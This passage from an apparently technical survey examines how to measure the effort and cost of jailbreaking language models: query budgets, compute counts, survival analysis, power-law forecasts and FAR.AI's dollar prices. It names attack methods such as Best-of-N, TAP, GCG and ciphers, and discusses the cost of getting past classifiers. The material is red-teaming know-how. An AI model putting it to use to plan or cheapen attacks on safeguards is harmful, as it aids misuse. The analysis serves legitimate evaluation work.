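where *D* is the development cost of the tool, *h* is the hours a person spends, *w* is the hourly wage, *c* is the cost of trying one candidate and *p* is the chance that a candidate succeeds. The last term follows from the fact that an attacker who succeeds with probability *p* on each try needs 1/*p* tries on average. FAR.AI's own dollar formula is more detailed, with corrections for near-duplicate candidates and for the cost of confirming a success.

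Guidance raises *p* but adds *hw*. If the attacker already has the tool, *D* is the same either way and drops out, so guidance pays when

$$hw < \frac{c}{p_{\text{random}}} - \frac{c}{p_{\text{expert}}}.$$

If each candidate costs $5 to try and the expert earns $100 an hour, finding one universal jailbreak against Grok 4.5 costs an average of $79 with random search and $6.50 with the expert's candidates. The saving of about $73 pays for roughly 45 minutes of the expert's work. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the averages are $278 and $11, and the saving of $267 pays for 2.7 hours.

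At the expert's success rates, an attacker who wants one jailbreak needs an average of 1.3 candidates on Grok 4.5 and 2.2 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, rather than 500. The expert could spend more than half an hour on each candidate for Grok, or well over an hour on each for Gemini, and still break even.

The calculation depends heavily on the price of a candidate. At 50 cents instead of $5, the break-even times drop to about 4 minutes and 16 minutes, and most attackers would do better to let the program run. The price should also include judging, since a person paid $100 an hour who spends three minutes reading the replies to each candidate adds $5.

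It depends surprisingly little on how good the expert is. If a person multiplies the success rate by *m*, the saving is

$$\frac{c}{p_{\text{random}}}\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right),$$

which can never exceed the cost of the random search. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, someone only five times better than chance would save $222, most of what the 26-fold expert saves. So the doubt about relying on a single red-teamer weighs more on the 26-fold figure than on the conclusion that some guidance is worth buying.

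A person's guidance becomes far more valuable as the target gets harder. If only one random attempt in 10,000 succeeded, random search would cost $50,000 on average. A person who improved the odds 26-fold would save about $48,000, enough to pay for 480 hours of work at the same wage. This assumes that the 26-fold improvement holds against much stronger defences, which nobody has shown.

The model also treats tries as independent, but candidates from one person tend to resemble each other, so they may all work or all fail. The average can then look attractive even when the attacker has a real risk of paying for the expert and getting nothing.

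### Spreading the cost of the tool

Improving each query by hand makes no sense when queries are cheap enough. The AI Security Institute's attack on Anthropic's classifiers, which paired a human-found jailbreak with an automated search, made 660,000 queries for about $330, or a twentieth of a cent each. At $100 an hour, an hour of an expert's time costs as much as 200,000 of those queries. Against the input classifier that protected OpenAI's GPT-5, the search used about 800,000 queries and cost about $210.

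Unexpectedly, the automated search handled the harder part of the attack. The team used the human-found jailbreak to get past the model's refusals and the search to get past the classifiers, and the Institute says the refusals are much easier to get past. Human skill went mainly into designing the search. Adding some basic prompting strategies took little effort but still made a large difference. On new questions about biological misuse, the average score for technical detail in the answers rose from zero to 25.5 per cent with the search alone, and to 68 per cent with those strategies added.

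The larger cost is development. If it takes 450 hours at $100 an hour, a little under three months of one person's full-time work, it costs $45,000. With a running cost of $330 per target, the attack costs $45,330 for a single target, or $780 per target if there are 100.

An attacker could instead pay someone $100 an hour to work by hand. For a single target, building the tool is cheaper only if the manual attack would take more than 453 hours. For 100 targets, the threshold falls to just under 8 hours per target. Only one attack on Anthropic's classifiers had fully succeeded in more than 3,700 hours of human red-teaming, so the tool could be worth building for a single target with a defence that strong.

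The $780 average holds only if the tool works on every target without changes. That's doubtful, since Anthropic and OpenAI both developed countermeasures after the Institute shared its results with them. If a skilled person had to spend 20 hours adjusting the tool for each new target, the average would rise to $2,780, including $2,000 for that person's time.

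## How success grows with queries and computing power

Dividing the effort of one attempt by its chance of success gives the effort needed for a jailbreak only if that chance stays the same from one attempt to the next, and often it doesn't. Suppose 1 per cent of first attempts succeed against each of two systems. In system A, every attempt on every request has an independent 1 per cent chance of working. In system B, 1 per cent of requests always work and the rest never do. A test with one attempt per request gives the same result for both.

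After *N* attempts per request, an attacker has broken 1 − 0.99^*N* of the requests on system A. This share is 63 per cent after 100 attempts and more than 99 per cent after 500. On system B, it is still 1 per cent. An attacker who wants an answer to one particular question needs 69 attempts for an even chance of getting it from system A, and will almost certainly never get it from system B.

Real systems fall somewhere between the two. Some requests work at once, some take thousands of attempts, and perhaps some never work. Testers have to plot success against budget to see where a system falls. In the 29-scenario comparison of people and automated search, such a curve would have shown whether the search's success rate had levelled off or was still rising as it approached its limit.

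### Giving every attack the same number of queries

*Fair ASR* compares 11 attacks under a shared limit on queries to the target. For *n* harmful requests and a limit of *B* queries per request, the success rate is

$$\text{ASR@}B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i(B),$$

where *s*ᵢ(*B*) is 1 if any of the first *B* queries on request *i* succeeded, and 0 otherwise. Refusals and practice queries count towards the limit.

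Which attack succeeds most often depends on how many queries the attacker can make. TAP uses one language model to write and refine attacks on another, while Best-of-N sends random variations of the same request. Against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, TAP had succeeded on 60.5 per cent of requests after five queries, compared with 43.5 per cent for Best-of-N. By 100 queries, Best-of-N was ahead, at 96.0 per cent to TAP's 91.5 per cent.

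The study also reports the average number of queries per request, counting each failed request at the full limit of 100. On GPT-4o, Best-of-N succeeded on 54.5 per cent of requests and averaged 64.2 queries. Failed requests account for 45.5 of the 64.2, so the successful ones took about 34 queries each. If the researchers had doubled the limit and no more requests had succeeded, the average would have risen to about 110 with no change in the model.

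Queries are a useful measure of effort because every attack has to send them, testers can count them exactly even on a closed commercial model, and each one exposes the attacker to rate limits and bans. But the count leaves out the attacker's own computing. ReNeLLM, the most successful program in the comparison, succeeded on 98.7 per cent of requests across five models with an average of only 3.9 queries, partly because its own language model rewrote each request, sometimes repeatedly, before sending anything to the target. The researchers therefore counted calls to the attacker's model separately, and found that no attack driven by a language model was the most efficient in both queries to the target and calls to the attacker's model.

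Counts of queries and computing power both leave out human work. CodeAttack, a set of eight templates that people wrote in advance, succeeded on 90.7 per cent of requests on average, with no more than eight queries for each. On the Llama model, a single template succeeded on 62 per cent of requests at the first try. *Fair ASR* acknowledges that its budget omits the work of developing templates by hand. Comparing attacks by query count therefore favours human attackers and anyone who reuses their work.

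### Dividing the effort by the successes

Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, trained a model to reason about where a conversation is heading before it replies. To measure how much harder this made an attacker's job, they divided the average budget spent per request, *b*, by the success rate, and compared the result with the same figure for the undefended model:

$$\hat{c} = \frac{b}{\text{ASR}}, \qquad \text{cost ratio} = \frac{\hat{c}_{\text{defended}}}{\hat{c}_{\text{undefended}}}.$$

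On system A, the attacker makes an average of exactly 100 attempts per success whatever limit the tester sets, provided that the attacker stops at the first success, because a higher limit raises the average number of attempts and the success rate in the same proportion. On system B, the average is 991 attempts per success with a limit of 10 and 9,901 with a limit of 100. The increase comes only from extra attempts on requests that never work.

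Across seven attacks that use several turns of conversation, the defence cut the average success rate from 74.9 to 14.5 per cent. The cost ratio ranged from 3.1 against the AMA attack to 121.9 against ICON.

The ratio of 121.9 depends on very few successful jailbreaks. Only 2 of the 120 test requests worked against the defended model, compared with 104 against the undefended one. An earlier version of the defence let through three and had a ratio of 82.9, so one extra jailbreak removed about a third of the measured protection. With no successes, the ratio would have been infinite. The attack stops after six attempts per request, so each of the 118 failures enters the average as six attempts, whether it would have worked on the seventh or never.

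Miah and colleagues measured effort in whatever unit suited each attack, such as conversation turns, fresh attempts or rounds of search. Dividing by the effort needed without defenses gives a ratio with no unit. But ten times as many turns may not be the same burden as ten times as many fresh attempts, so averaging the ratios across attacks would make little sense.

A developer can also raise the ratio by making the model refuse more. One experimental version cut the success rate of the X-Teaming attack to 0.8 per cent, but it refused 36.7 per cent of the harmless requests in one test, compared with 7.0 per cent for the final version.

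### Adding up the computing

In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) counted arithmetic operations instead of queries. Running a language model takes roughly 2*NL* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *L* is the number of tokens (word fragments) it processes. They added up the operations used by the target, any model the attacker uses and the judge that grades the replies. Their main measure is the average number of operations per request when an attack has succeeded on half the requests.

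They tested ten small open models with three attacks: ready-made templates, a language model that rewrites failed attempts, and GCG, the early optimizer. Each attack had at most ten steps per request. On one model with no safety training, all three broke every request within ten steps, so their success rates at that point were equal. But breaking half of the requests took 59.3 trillion operations with GCG and 9.2 trillion with templates, because each GCG step runs 128 candidates through the model.

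Between the smallest and largest models of the Qwen2.5 family, the computing power needed to succeed on half the requests rose 20-fold for GCG but only 2.8-fold for templates. Most of the GCG increase comes from the larger model's size rather than greater resistance. That model has about 15 times as many parameters, so the same number of GCG steps takes roughly 15 times as much computing power. On a commercial service, the provider's hardware does that work and the attacker just pays the listed price.

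Safety training could raise or lower the computing power an attack needed. GCG never broke half the requests on the original Qwen3-4B model, but it did on a version with extra safety training, using 189 trillion operations. Templates needed slightly more computation on the same version, 24.5 trillion operations instead of 21.2 trillion. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the extra training used attacks in natural language, while GCG produces strings unlike anything in that training.

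The absolute totals need some caution because, by the paper's own formula, one pass of the judge takes about 32 trillion operations, more than several of the published totals for a whole attack. The method is also hard to apply to closed models, whose developers don't usually publish the parameter counts it requires.

Counting operations leaves out a person's thinking. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024), which uses similar accounting, points out that a look-up table of ready-made jailbreaks would count as an attack that uses no operations. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research, measures both tokens and elapsed time. Elapsed time would include the hours a person spends reading and thinking during an attack, but not the work done before it.

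### Time to the first jailbreak

When a jailbreak test fails, the tester learns only that success would have taken more effort than the test allowed. Similarly, a medical study that follows patients for five years shows only that the survivors live longer than that. Statisticians call such results censored and use survival analysis to handle them.

*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) applied these methods to AI agents, which can use tools as well as talk. An automated attacker tried to get each agent to complete 44 harmful tasks, each worded in four ways. It could try up to ten strategies per prompt, with up to ten turns of conversation per strategy. The paper measures "time" by the number of strategies tried, not in hours.

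If *S* is the number of the first strategy that works, the discovery curve is the probability that *S* is at most *s*, for each *s* from 1 to 10. The researchers estimated it with the Kaplan–Meier formula,

$$\widehat{\text{Dis}}(s) = 1-\prod_{k\le s}\left(1-\frac{d_k}{n_k}\right),$$

where *n*ₖ is the number of runs still going when strategy *k* begins and *d*ₖ is the number that first succeed with it. Every failed run in this study stopped after ten strategies, so the formula gives the same answer as simply counting successes.

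The Kaplan–Meier estimator becomes useful when runs stop at different points, as they do with human testers. Suppose ten people attack a system. One succeeds in the first hour, four then give up, and one of the remaining five succeeds in the second hour. The estimated chance of success within two hours is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28 per cent. Counting the four who left as failures would give 20 per cent, and leaving them out would give 33 per cent. The estimator assumes that those who left had the same prospects as those who stayed. People tend to give up when they are stuck, so 28 per cent is probably too high.

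Talokar and colleagues reduced each curve to one number by adding up its values over the ten strategies. Suppose an attacker eventually succeeds on half the prompts on each of two models. The final success rate is 50 per cent for both, but the sum is 5 for a model where all the successes come with the first strategy and 0.5 for one where they all come with the tenth.

On English prompts, the attacker completed its whole plan about 85 per cent of the time against Qwen3-Next and about 29 per cent against Claude Sonnet 4.5. The other 71 per cent or so of the Claude runs were censored, meaning they ended before the attacker succeeded, so the typical effort needed to break Claude is known only to exceed ten strategies.

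The hazard is the chance that the next strategy works, given that all the earlier ones failed. It stays at 1 per cent on system A, while on system B it is 1 per cent for the first strategy and zero afterwards. On a mixed set of requests, the hazard usually falls over time because the easy requests are jailbroken early and drop out, even if no single request gets harder. A falling hazard therefore doesn't show that the attacker is running out of ideas.

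Researchers use hazard ratios to compare conditions. Talokar and colleagues compared attacks in six other languages with English attacks on the same harmful task, so that a harder mix of tasks couldn't distort the comparison. For Qwen3-Next in Telugu, the 95 per cent interval for the ratio was 0.44 to 0.74, so each new strategy was roughly a quarter to a half less likely to succeed than in English. For Gemini 3 Flash in Urdu, the interval was 1.18 to 2.08, so attacks succeeded faster than in English. GPT-5.1 showed no clear difference in any language. The Telugu result may have little to do with safeguards, because in the conversations Qwen3-Next often appeared to use its tools badly and fail to finish the task.

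### Predicting large budgets from small ones

Sending every harmful request thousands of times is expensive, so researchers have tried to predict success at large budgets from small tests. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) tested its attack on 159 requests, with up to 10,000 attempts each. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the attack succeeded on 41 per cent of the requests within 100 attempts and 78 per cent within 10,000. If all the requests had been equally hard, a 41 per cent success rate after 100 attempts would have risen to more than 99 per cent after 1,000. The rate grew far more slowly because the easier requests succeeded early, leaving the harder ones.

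The measured curves roughly followed a power law,

$$-\log(\text{ASR@}N) = aN^{-b},$$

where *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each model. Hughes and colleagues fitted the law to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the success rate at the end of the run, after 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and audio. The predictions were off by 4.6 percentage points on average. They were consistently too low on the models that the attack broke most often.

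Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, derived a similar law from the differences between requests. They assume that each request has its own fixed chance of success per attempt, and that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For large *N* this gives

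$$\text{ASR@}N \approx 1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha},$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The exponent α depends on how many requests have a chance close to zero. The more there are, the smaller α is and the more slowly the attacker gets through them.

Their estimator, SABER, finds α from a small test of *n* attempts per request and scales up the success rate observed there:

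$$\widehat{\text{ASR@}N} = 1-(1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

Suppose 100 attempts leave 25 per cent of requests unbroken and α is 0.4. Making ten times as many attempts divides the unbroken share by 10^0.4, or about 2.5, so the predicted success rate after 1,000 attempts is 90 per cent.

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which assumes each request's observed success rate is its true rate, was off by 12.04 points. If all 100 attempts at a request fail, this method predicts that it will never succeed, so it misses requests that would first succeed on, say, the 300th attempt. SABER's largest error was about 6 points, when it predicted 82.5 per cent and the true figure was 88.6.

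The formula can also be solved for the number of attempts an attacker needs to reach a given success rate, which is closer to a measure of effort. In three tests of how many attempts it takes to break 95 per cent of requests, SABER predicted 466, 382 and 197, and the true figures were 484, 320 and 223. Solving for attempts magnifies errors. With α at 0.4, overestimating the unbroken share by 10 per cent inflates the estimated number of attempts by about 27 per cent.

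### Where the predictions break down

Some requests may never work, however many times the attacker tries. SABER's basic formula uses a beta distribution, which rules this out, so its predicted success rate always approaches 100 per cent as attempts increase. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a fraction π of requests is unbreakable and the curve levels off at 1 − π. But π is hard to estimate from a short test, because a request that never works and one that works once in 10,000 attempts will nearly always look identical after 100 attempts.

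Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the fixed exponent. He models request difficulty using a distribution with fewer extremely hard requests, so the exponent rises slowly as the number of attempts grows. A fixed exponent fitted to a small test would therefore predict too little success at large numbers of attempts. Both earlier studies had errors in that direction, since Feng and colleagues also report that SABER's predictions tend to be too low, though other causes could produce the same pattern. Biroli reports that his model predicts success at 10,000 attempts from tests of at most 100, but he tested it on open models with no more than 9 billion parameters.

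His analysis also suggests an explanation for a sudden speed-up that other researchers have seen at very large budgets. Any finite test set has a hardest request, and once only a few requests have yet to succeed, the curve depends on their individual chances of success rather than on the general mix. The speed-up may therefore come from the size of the test set rather than a change in how the attack works.

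Grading errors add up too. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless refusal in 1,000 as a success, then after 1,000 attempts it will have flagged 63 per cent of the requests that never worked, and system B will look like system A. Hughes and colleagues removed the false successes by checking every flagged reply by hand, but the program had already stopped working on those requests. As a result, the curve for two models seemed to level off, although more attempts might have broken further requests.

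All three prediction methods also assume that attempts are independent. Attacks that learn from their failures don't meet that assumption, and Biroli explicitly excludes them from his model. How far a forecast extrapolates also matters. SABER's main test covered a tenfold increase in attempts, whereas going from 100 attempts to the 660,000 queries in the AI Security Institute's attack on Anthropic's classifiers would be a 6,600-fold increase.

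### When a person steps in

In these experiments, no one intervened partway through an automated run. The nearest evidence comes from Hughes and colleagues, who combined Best-of-N with many-shot jailbreaking, an existing technique, before starting the search. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the attempts per request needed to reach a 74 per cent success rate fell from 6,000 to 274.

Those two figures can show how the choice of measure affects the result. In a hypothetical first run, plain search takes 6,000 queries to succeed on a single request, at one query per second and 300 tokens per query. In a second run, a person looks at the results after 1,000 queries, spends two hours working out that a second technique would help, and then succeeds within 274 more. These later queries are 10,000 tokens each because the technique adds a lot of text. All the figures except the 6,000 and the 274 are invented.

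| | Program alone | With a person stepping in |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 6,000 | 1,274 |
| Tokens processed by the target | 1.8 million | 3.0 million |
| Elapsed time | 1 hour 40 minutes | 2 hours 21 minutes |
| Person's working time | none | 2 hours |

The person's help makes the attack nearly five times as efficient by query count, but the program does better alone when measured by computing or elapsed time. The ranking by elapsed time reverses if the same idea works on 100 such requests. Handling them one after another would take the program about 167 hours alone and about 10 hours with the person's help, because the person spends two hours thinking only once.

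Dividing effort by successes hides the effect of a person's new idea, because it averages the queries from before and after the person steps in. Survival analysis can separate them. The Cox model, which Talokar and colleagues used to compare languages, can include a variable that switches from 0 to 1 when the person steps in, and its hazard ratio estimates how much faster success comes afterwards. But people are most likely to step in when a search is stuck, so the runs they join are harder than average, and a simple comparison would understate the value of their help. Testers could avoid this bias by choosing at random which runs get help, and when.

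An intervention also undermines any forecast made before it. A curve fitted to the first 1,000 queries describes plain search. If a person then changes the attack, each query has a new chance of success, and the old exponent no longer applies. A tester could fit a new curve to the later queries, but neither curve would help predict how long a person takes to think of a change, or whether they think of one.

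## Putting a dollar price on a jailbreak

Two attacks can rank differently depending on whether effort is measured in queries, computing power or working time. A common unit would help, and money is the obvious one. In July 2026, FAR.AI priced jailbreaks in dollars for its AI Security Leaderboard. Its headline range runs from $58 to more than $14,000, but it calculated those two figures in different ways.

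### The formula

Timm and colleagues imagine an attacker with a pool of ready-made candidate attacks, who tests them in random order and stops at the first universal jailbreak. With simplified symbols, the expected price is

$$\text{price} = c \times \left[K_1 + s\,(K - K_1)\right] \times \frac{V}{W} \times R.$$

The first factor, *c*, is the average cost of one attempt. It depends on the length of the requests and replies and on the model's listed price.

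The term in square brackets is the average number of attempts per candidate. The attacker first screens each candidate as FAR.AI's test did, on *K*₁ = 8 requests with a pass mark of four. A share *s* of the candidates pass, and the attacker runs those on more requests, up to a total of *K* = 103, to confirm that they are universal. If one candidate in ten passes the screen, the average is 8 + 0.1 × 95, or 17.5 attempts.

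The figure of 103 attempts comes from a standard sample-size calculation. With that many attempts, the attacker has about an 80 per cent chance of accepting a candidate jailbreak that works 85 per cent of the time, and about a 5 per cent chance of accepting one that works 75 per cent of the time. Narrowing that ten-point gap to five points would take 441 attempts. FAR.AI had only 72 requests per domain, so the 103-attempt check describes what a hypothetical attacker would do, not the test FAR.AI ran.

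The attacker expects to try *V*/*W* candidates, where *V* is the number in the pool and *W* is the number that succeed. If two candidates in 100 are universal, the attacker tries 50 on average. Borderline candidates count as fractions of a success. With FAR.AI's settings, a candidate that worked on 70 per cent of requests adds about 0.01 to *W*, one at 75 per cent adds about 0.36, and one at 80 per cent adds about 0.96.

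The last factor, *R*, corrects for near-duplicates. Ten successful jailbreaks may exploit ten separate weaknesses or be variations on one trick, and Timm and colleagues consider the model more exposed in the first case. They compare the components of every pair of successes. If no pair shares a component, *R* is 1. If there are two successes and half of their distinct components appear in both, *R* is 1.5.

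At 5 cents an attempt, the example costs $0.05 × 17.5 × 50 × 1.5, or about $66. An attacker who skipped the screen and ran all 103 attempts on every candidate would pay about $386.

The duplicate correction is hard to justify for this particular attacker. Someone who draws candidates at random, with a 2 per cent chance of success each time, needs 50 draws on average whether or not the successes resemble each other. The correction also grows with the number of successes. For *m* equally reliable successes, where each pair shares a fraction ρ of its components,

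$$R = 1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

If all 1,000 candidates in a pool worked and each pair had a 10 per cent overlap, *R* would be about 101. The formula would then include the cost of 101 candidates, although the attacker would need only the first. It therefore tends to overestimate the cost of jailbreaking the weakest models, against which the most candidates succeed. The correction makes more sense as a guide to repairs, because a developer who fixes one trick also stops its variations.

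### Prices by model and domain

| Domain | Grok 4.5, with screening | Grok 4.5, no screening | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with screening | Gemini 3.1 Pro, no screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Biological | more than $14,200 | more than $14,200 | more than $14,200 | more than $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
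| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the entry is "more than $14,200" in every domain, because random search found no universal jailbreaks.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives a third price for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain of $24, which is what FAR.AI spent on that domain divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found there. The same tests therefore give a price of $24, $206 or $954, a 40-fold range.

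The difference between $206 and $954 comes from screening. Most of the gap between $24 and $206 probably comes from how the formula discounts borderline and similar jailbreaks. Screening can't explain much of that gap, because FAR.AI's own test also began with an eight-request screen.

The method also affects which domain looks weakest. The announcement presents cyber as Grok 4.5's cheapest domain, at $24, but under both versions of the formula it is the most expensive of the four domains in which random search broke the model. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the chemical domain is the cheapest of the four for an attacker who screens and the second most expensive for one who doesn't. A developer shouldn't rely on these prices alone to decide which domain to fix first.

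The announcement also overstates what $58 buys. Under the technical report's definition, $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain. The announcement describes it as enough to develop an attack that draws out harmful information in every domain tested, but neither random search nor the expert found a universal biological jailbreak for Grok 4.5.

The ranking of the models is much steadier. Timm and colleagues varied the number of screening requests and recalculated each model's median price across the five domains. Grok 4.5's price ranged from $122 with three requests to $323 with 30, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from $285 to $979. Gemini was more expensive than Grok at every setting, and both stayed far below the figure for the other two models.

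In one sensitivity test, Timm and colleagues raised the success rate that a universal jailbreak must reach, and the price fell, even though a stricter standard should make jailbreaks rarer and more expensive to find. This happened because the sample-size calculation needs fewer attempts to confirm a very high success rate (25 for a 90 per cent standard, by the same formula), which saved more than the extra searching cost. A good part of the price therefore comes from confirming the success rate statistically. A real attacker could avoid most of that cost by using a promising jailbreak right away and searching again if it failed.

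### Where "more than $14,200" comes from

When no candidate succeeds, *W* is zero and the formula gives an infinite price. Timm and colleagues replace the zero using the rule of three, a statistical shortcut for tests with no successes. If each candidate has a probability *p* of being universal, the chance that all *N* candidates fail is (1 − *p*)^*N*. That chance drops below 5 per cent once *p* exceeds roughly

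$$\frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

After 1,000 failures, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about three candidates in 1,000 are universal. An attacker drawing from the same pool would then need at least 334 candidates on average, and the cost of those candidates is the lower bound in dollars.

The bound depends on the size of the test as well as on the model. With 10,000 failed candidates, it would be about $142,000 for the same models. Timm and colleagues call it a "statistical ceiling" because it is the highest price that a test of this size can support.

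They also write that, if a jailbreak exists, "an attacker will have to spend at least" this amount. That is too strong, because the rule limits only the average cost, and a lucky attacker can pay much less. If exactly three candidates in 1,000 were universal, about 26 per cent of attackers would find one within their first 100 candidates, and about 63 per cent would pay less than the average cost to find one.

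The bound also applies only to attacks assembled at random from FAR.AI's 67 components, and an attacker with a better idea isn't limited to those. In July 2026, days before FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Kahn (2026) reported in *U.K. agency finds 'universal jailbreaks' unlock dangerous cyber capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6* that a British agency had found universal jailbreaks, whereas FAR.AI found none among its candidates. OpenAI may have fixed those vulnerabilities before FAR.AI's test, and the agency may define "universal" differently. Still, the report is a good reason not to treat $14,200 as the minimum any attacker would pay.

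Even within the pool, 1,000 candidates are a tiny sample of the more than 100 million valid combinations the components allow. If one in 10,000 of these combinations were a universal jailbreak, the pool would contain more than 10,000 of them, but a random sample of 1,000 would still contain none about 90 per cent of the time.

### Comparing the bound with the other prices

Timm and colleagues report a bound of $14,200 both with and without screening, even though screening should make failed searches much cheaper. When they varied the number of screening requests from 0 to 30, the bound stayed between $13,900 and $14,200. If almost no candidates pass the screen, the attacker makes about eight attempts on each instead of 103, so the bound should fall to about $1,100.

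They don't explain why. The figures fit a calculation that counts nearly the full 103 attempts for every candidate, as though almost all of them had passed the screen. Raising the pass mark to 85 per cent of the screening requests has a little more effect, lowering the bound to $12,500.

The bound is also the same for all four models, although their prices and reply lengths differ. Claude Fable 5's service rejected every plain harmful request in FAR.AI's baseline test before the model generated anything, while GPT-5.6 Sol's service rejected few outside biology and cyber, so their costs per attempt should differ too. FAR.AI appears to have used a common cost for every bound. For a pool of 1,000 candidates, that cost is about $42 per candidate in a single domain. The whole random search on Gemini 3.1 Pro cost about $5 per candidate for all five domains, based on its 18 jailbreaks at an average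 of $278 each.

So the $14,200 isn't comparable with most of the finite prices. Setting it beside Grok 4.5's cyber price of $206 suggests a 69-fold difference in cost, but only the $206 includes the savings from screening. Without screening, the comparison is $954 with $14,200, or about 15-fold. With screening on both sides, it is $206 with roughly $1,100, or about fivefold. (Both ratios would be somewhat larger without the duplicate correction, which raises only the finite prices.)

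The headline comparison has a similar problem. Grok 4.5's $58 is total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found. For a model with no successes, the same method would divide spending by three, the largest number of successes that the rule of three allows. If testing Claude Fable 5 cost about $5,000, as testing Gemini did, the lower bound on its price per jailbreak would be about $1,700, which is 29 times Grok's price and six times Gemini's.

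Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol clearly resisted these attacks better than the other two models. The real difference in cost may be well over a hundredfold, as FAR.AI says in its announcement, but a test of 1,000 candidates is too small to establish that.

### Newer models

The published prices cover models current in July 2026, and FAR.AI plans to add new models as developers release them. Gray Swan, a company that tests models for harmful capabilities, already covers some later releases in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, but the tracker reports the chance that a single attempt breaks the safeguards rather than a dollar price. In the chemical domain, that chance is 1.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 per cent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon.

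A 1.4 per cent success rate works out to one success per 71 attempts on average, but multiplying 71 by the price of an attempt wouldn't give a comparable figure. That calculation assumes every attempt has the same chance of success, and it gives the price of a single successful attempt rather than of a universal jailbreak.

### What the price leaves out

*Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, describes all of FAR.AI's prices as the cost in API credits, meaning what the developer charges for using a model through its programming interface. The prices don't include the attacker's time. According to the interview, a determined expert would need weeks to break OpenAI's and Anthropic's strongest systems. At $100 an hour, three 40-hour weeks would cost $12,000, nearly as much as the bound.

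The attacker would also need a way to recognise success. One of FAR.AI's graders compared each reply with a list of harmful details. The researchers built these lists with another AI model whose safeguards they had already broken. The formula counts only the tokens of the model under attack, so it leaves out this preparation and the cost of running the graders.

The prices also don't include the work of building the toolkit. According to the announcement, anyone can find the building blocks of some of the jailbreaks by searching for about fifteen minutes. But developers tend to patch widely shared attacks, so Timm and colleagues mostly adapted what they found and then tested the new versions.

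The formula also leaves out the cost of replacing lost accounts. Running 334 candidates through the eight-request screen means sending almost 2,700 harmful requests, and confirming every candidate would take more than 34,000. An ordinary customer would probably lose accounts along the way.

All of these omissions make the attack look cheaper than it would be for a newcomer, but leaving out adaptive attacks can make it look more expensive. Timm and colleagues say adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. For example, anyone with the AI Security Institute's finished attack tool could have run it against an earlier Anthropic system for about $330, far less than $14,200.

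### Whether the answers are any good

FAR.AI's graders checked whether a reply was detailed and relevant, but not whether it was correct. If a jailbreak also makes the model less accurate, the attacker gets less for the money. Researchers call this loss of accuracy the jailbreak tax, and early estimates were high. The Cognitive Revolution mentions work at ETH Zurich that found accuracy drops of up to 92 per cent.

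The tax appears to be much smaller on more capable models. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on five of Anthropic's Claude models using harmless science questions, mostly in biology. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of prompting for the answer and kept the best result. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1 per cent of its normal accuracy on average. Opus 4.6, at maximum reasoning effort, lost 7.7 per cent. Even when jailbroken, it scored higher on all five benchmarks than the older Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

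Much of the loss in accuracy came from jailbreaks that disguise the request with a cipher. Weaker models often couldn't decode the text, so they couldn't attempt the question. Most of the stronger models lost less than a tenth of their accuracy under jailbreaks without ciphers, such as role-play.

Attackers can't always choose the jailbreak that reduces a model's accuracy least, because it also has to get past the classifiers. Zhu and colleagues tested this with 25 harmful biology requests on three models that Anthropic protects with classifiers. One complex cipher got 52 to 92 per cent of the requests through, depending on the model, but reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. The AI Security Institute's automated attack got 92 to 100 per cent through and reduced accuracy by less than 5 per cent. Tuning that attack further against the classifier didn't make the answers worse. Attackers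 with the best tools therefore lose almost no accuracy, and Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks making answers worse when arguing that a model is safe.

Most of this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, and a weapons project would need much longer chains of reasoning. Across the five models, jailbreaks reduced accuracy by 21.8 per cent on the benchmark that needed the most reasoning and by 12.0 per cent on the one that needed the least. In a preliminary test, a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals was given an agentic task, and a subset of the jailbreaks reduced its performance by 40 per cent on average.

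Small losses in accuracy can also add up over a long task. Suppose a process has ten steps that each need a correct answer, and a jailbreak makes each answer 7.7 per cent less likely to be right. If errors at different steps are independent, the chance of getting all ten right falls by about 55 per cent. Someone who can check each answer will catch many of those errors, but a novice may not notice them until the process fails.

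## Measuring resistance in expert hours

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures working time, which FAR.AI's dollar prices leave out. Its red-teamers attack a system until they have a universal jailbreak, then report how long an expert needed.

### What the timed tests found

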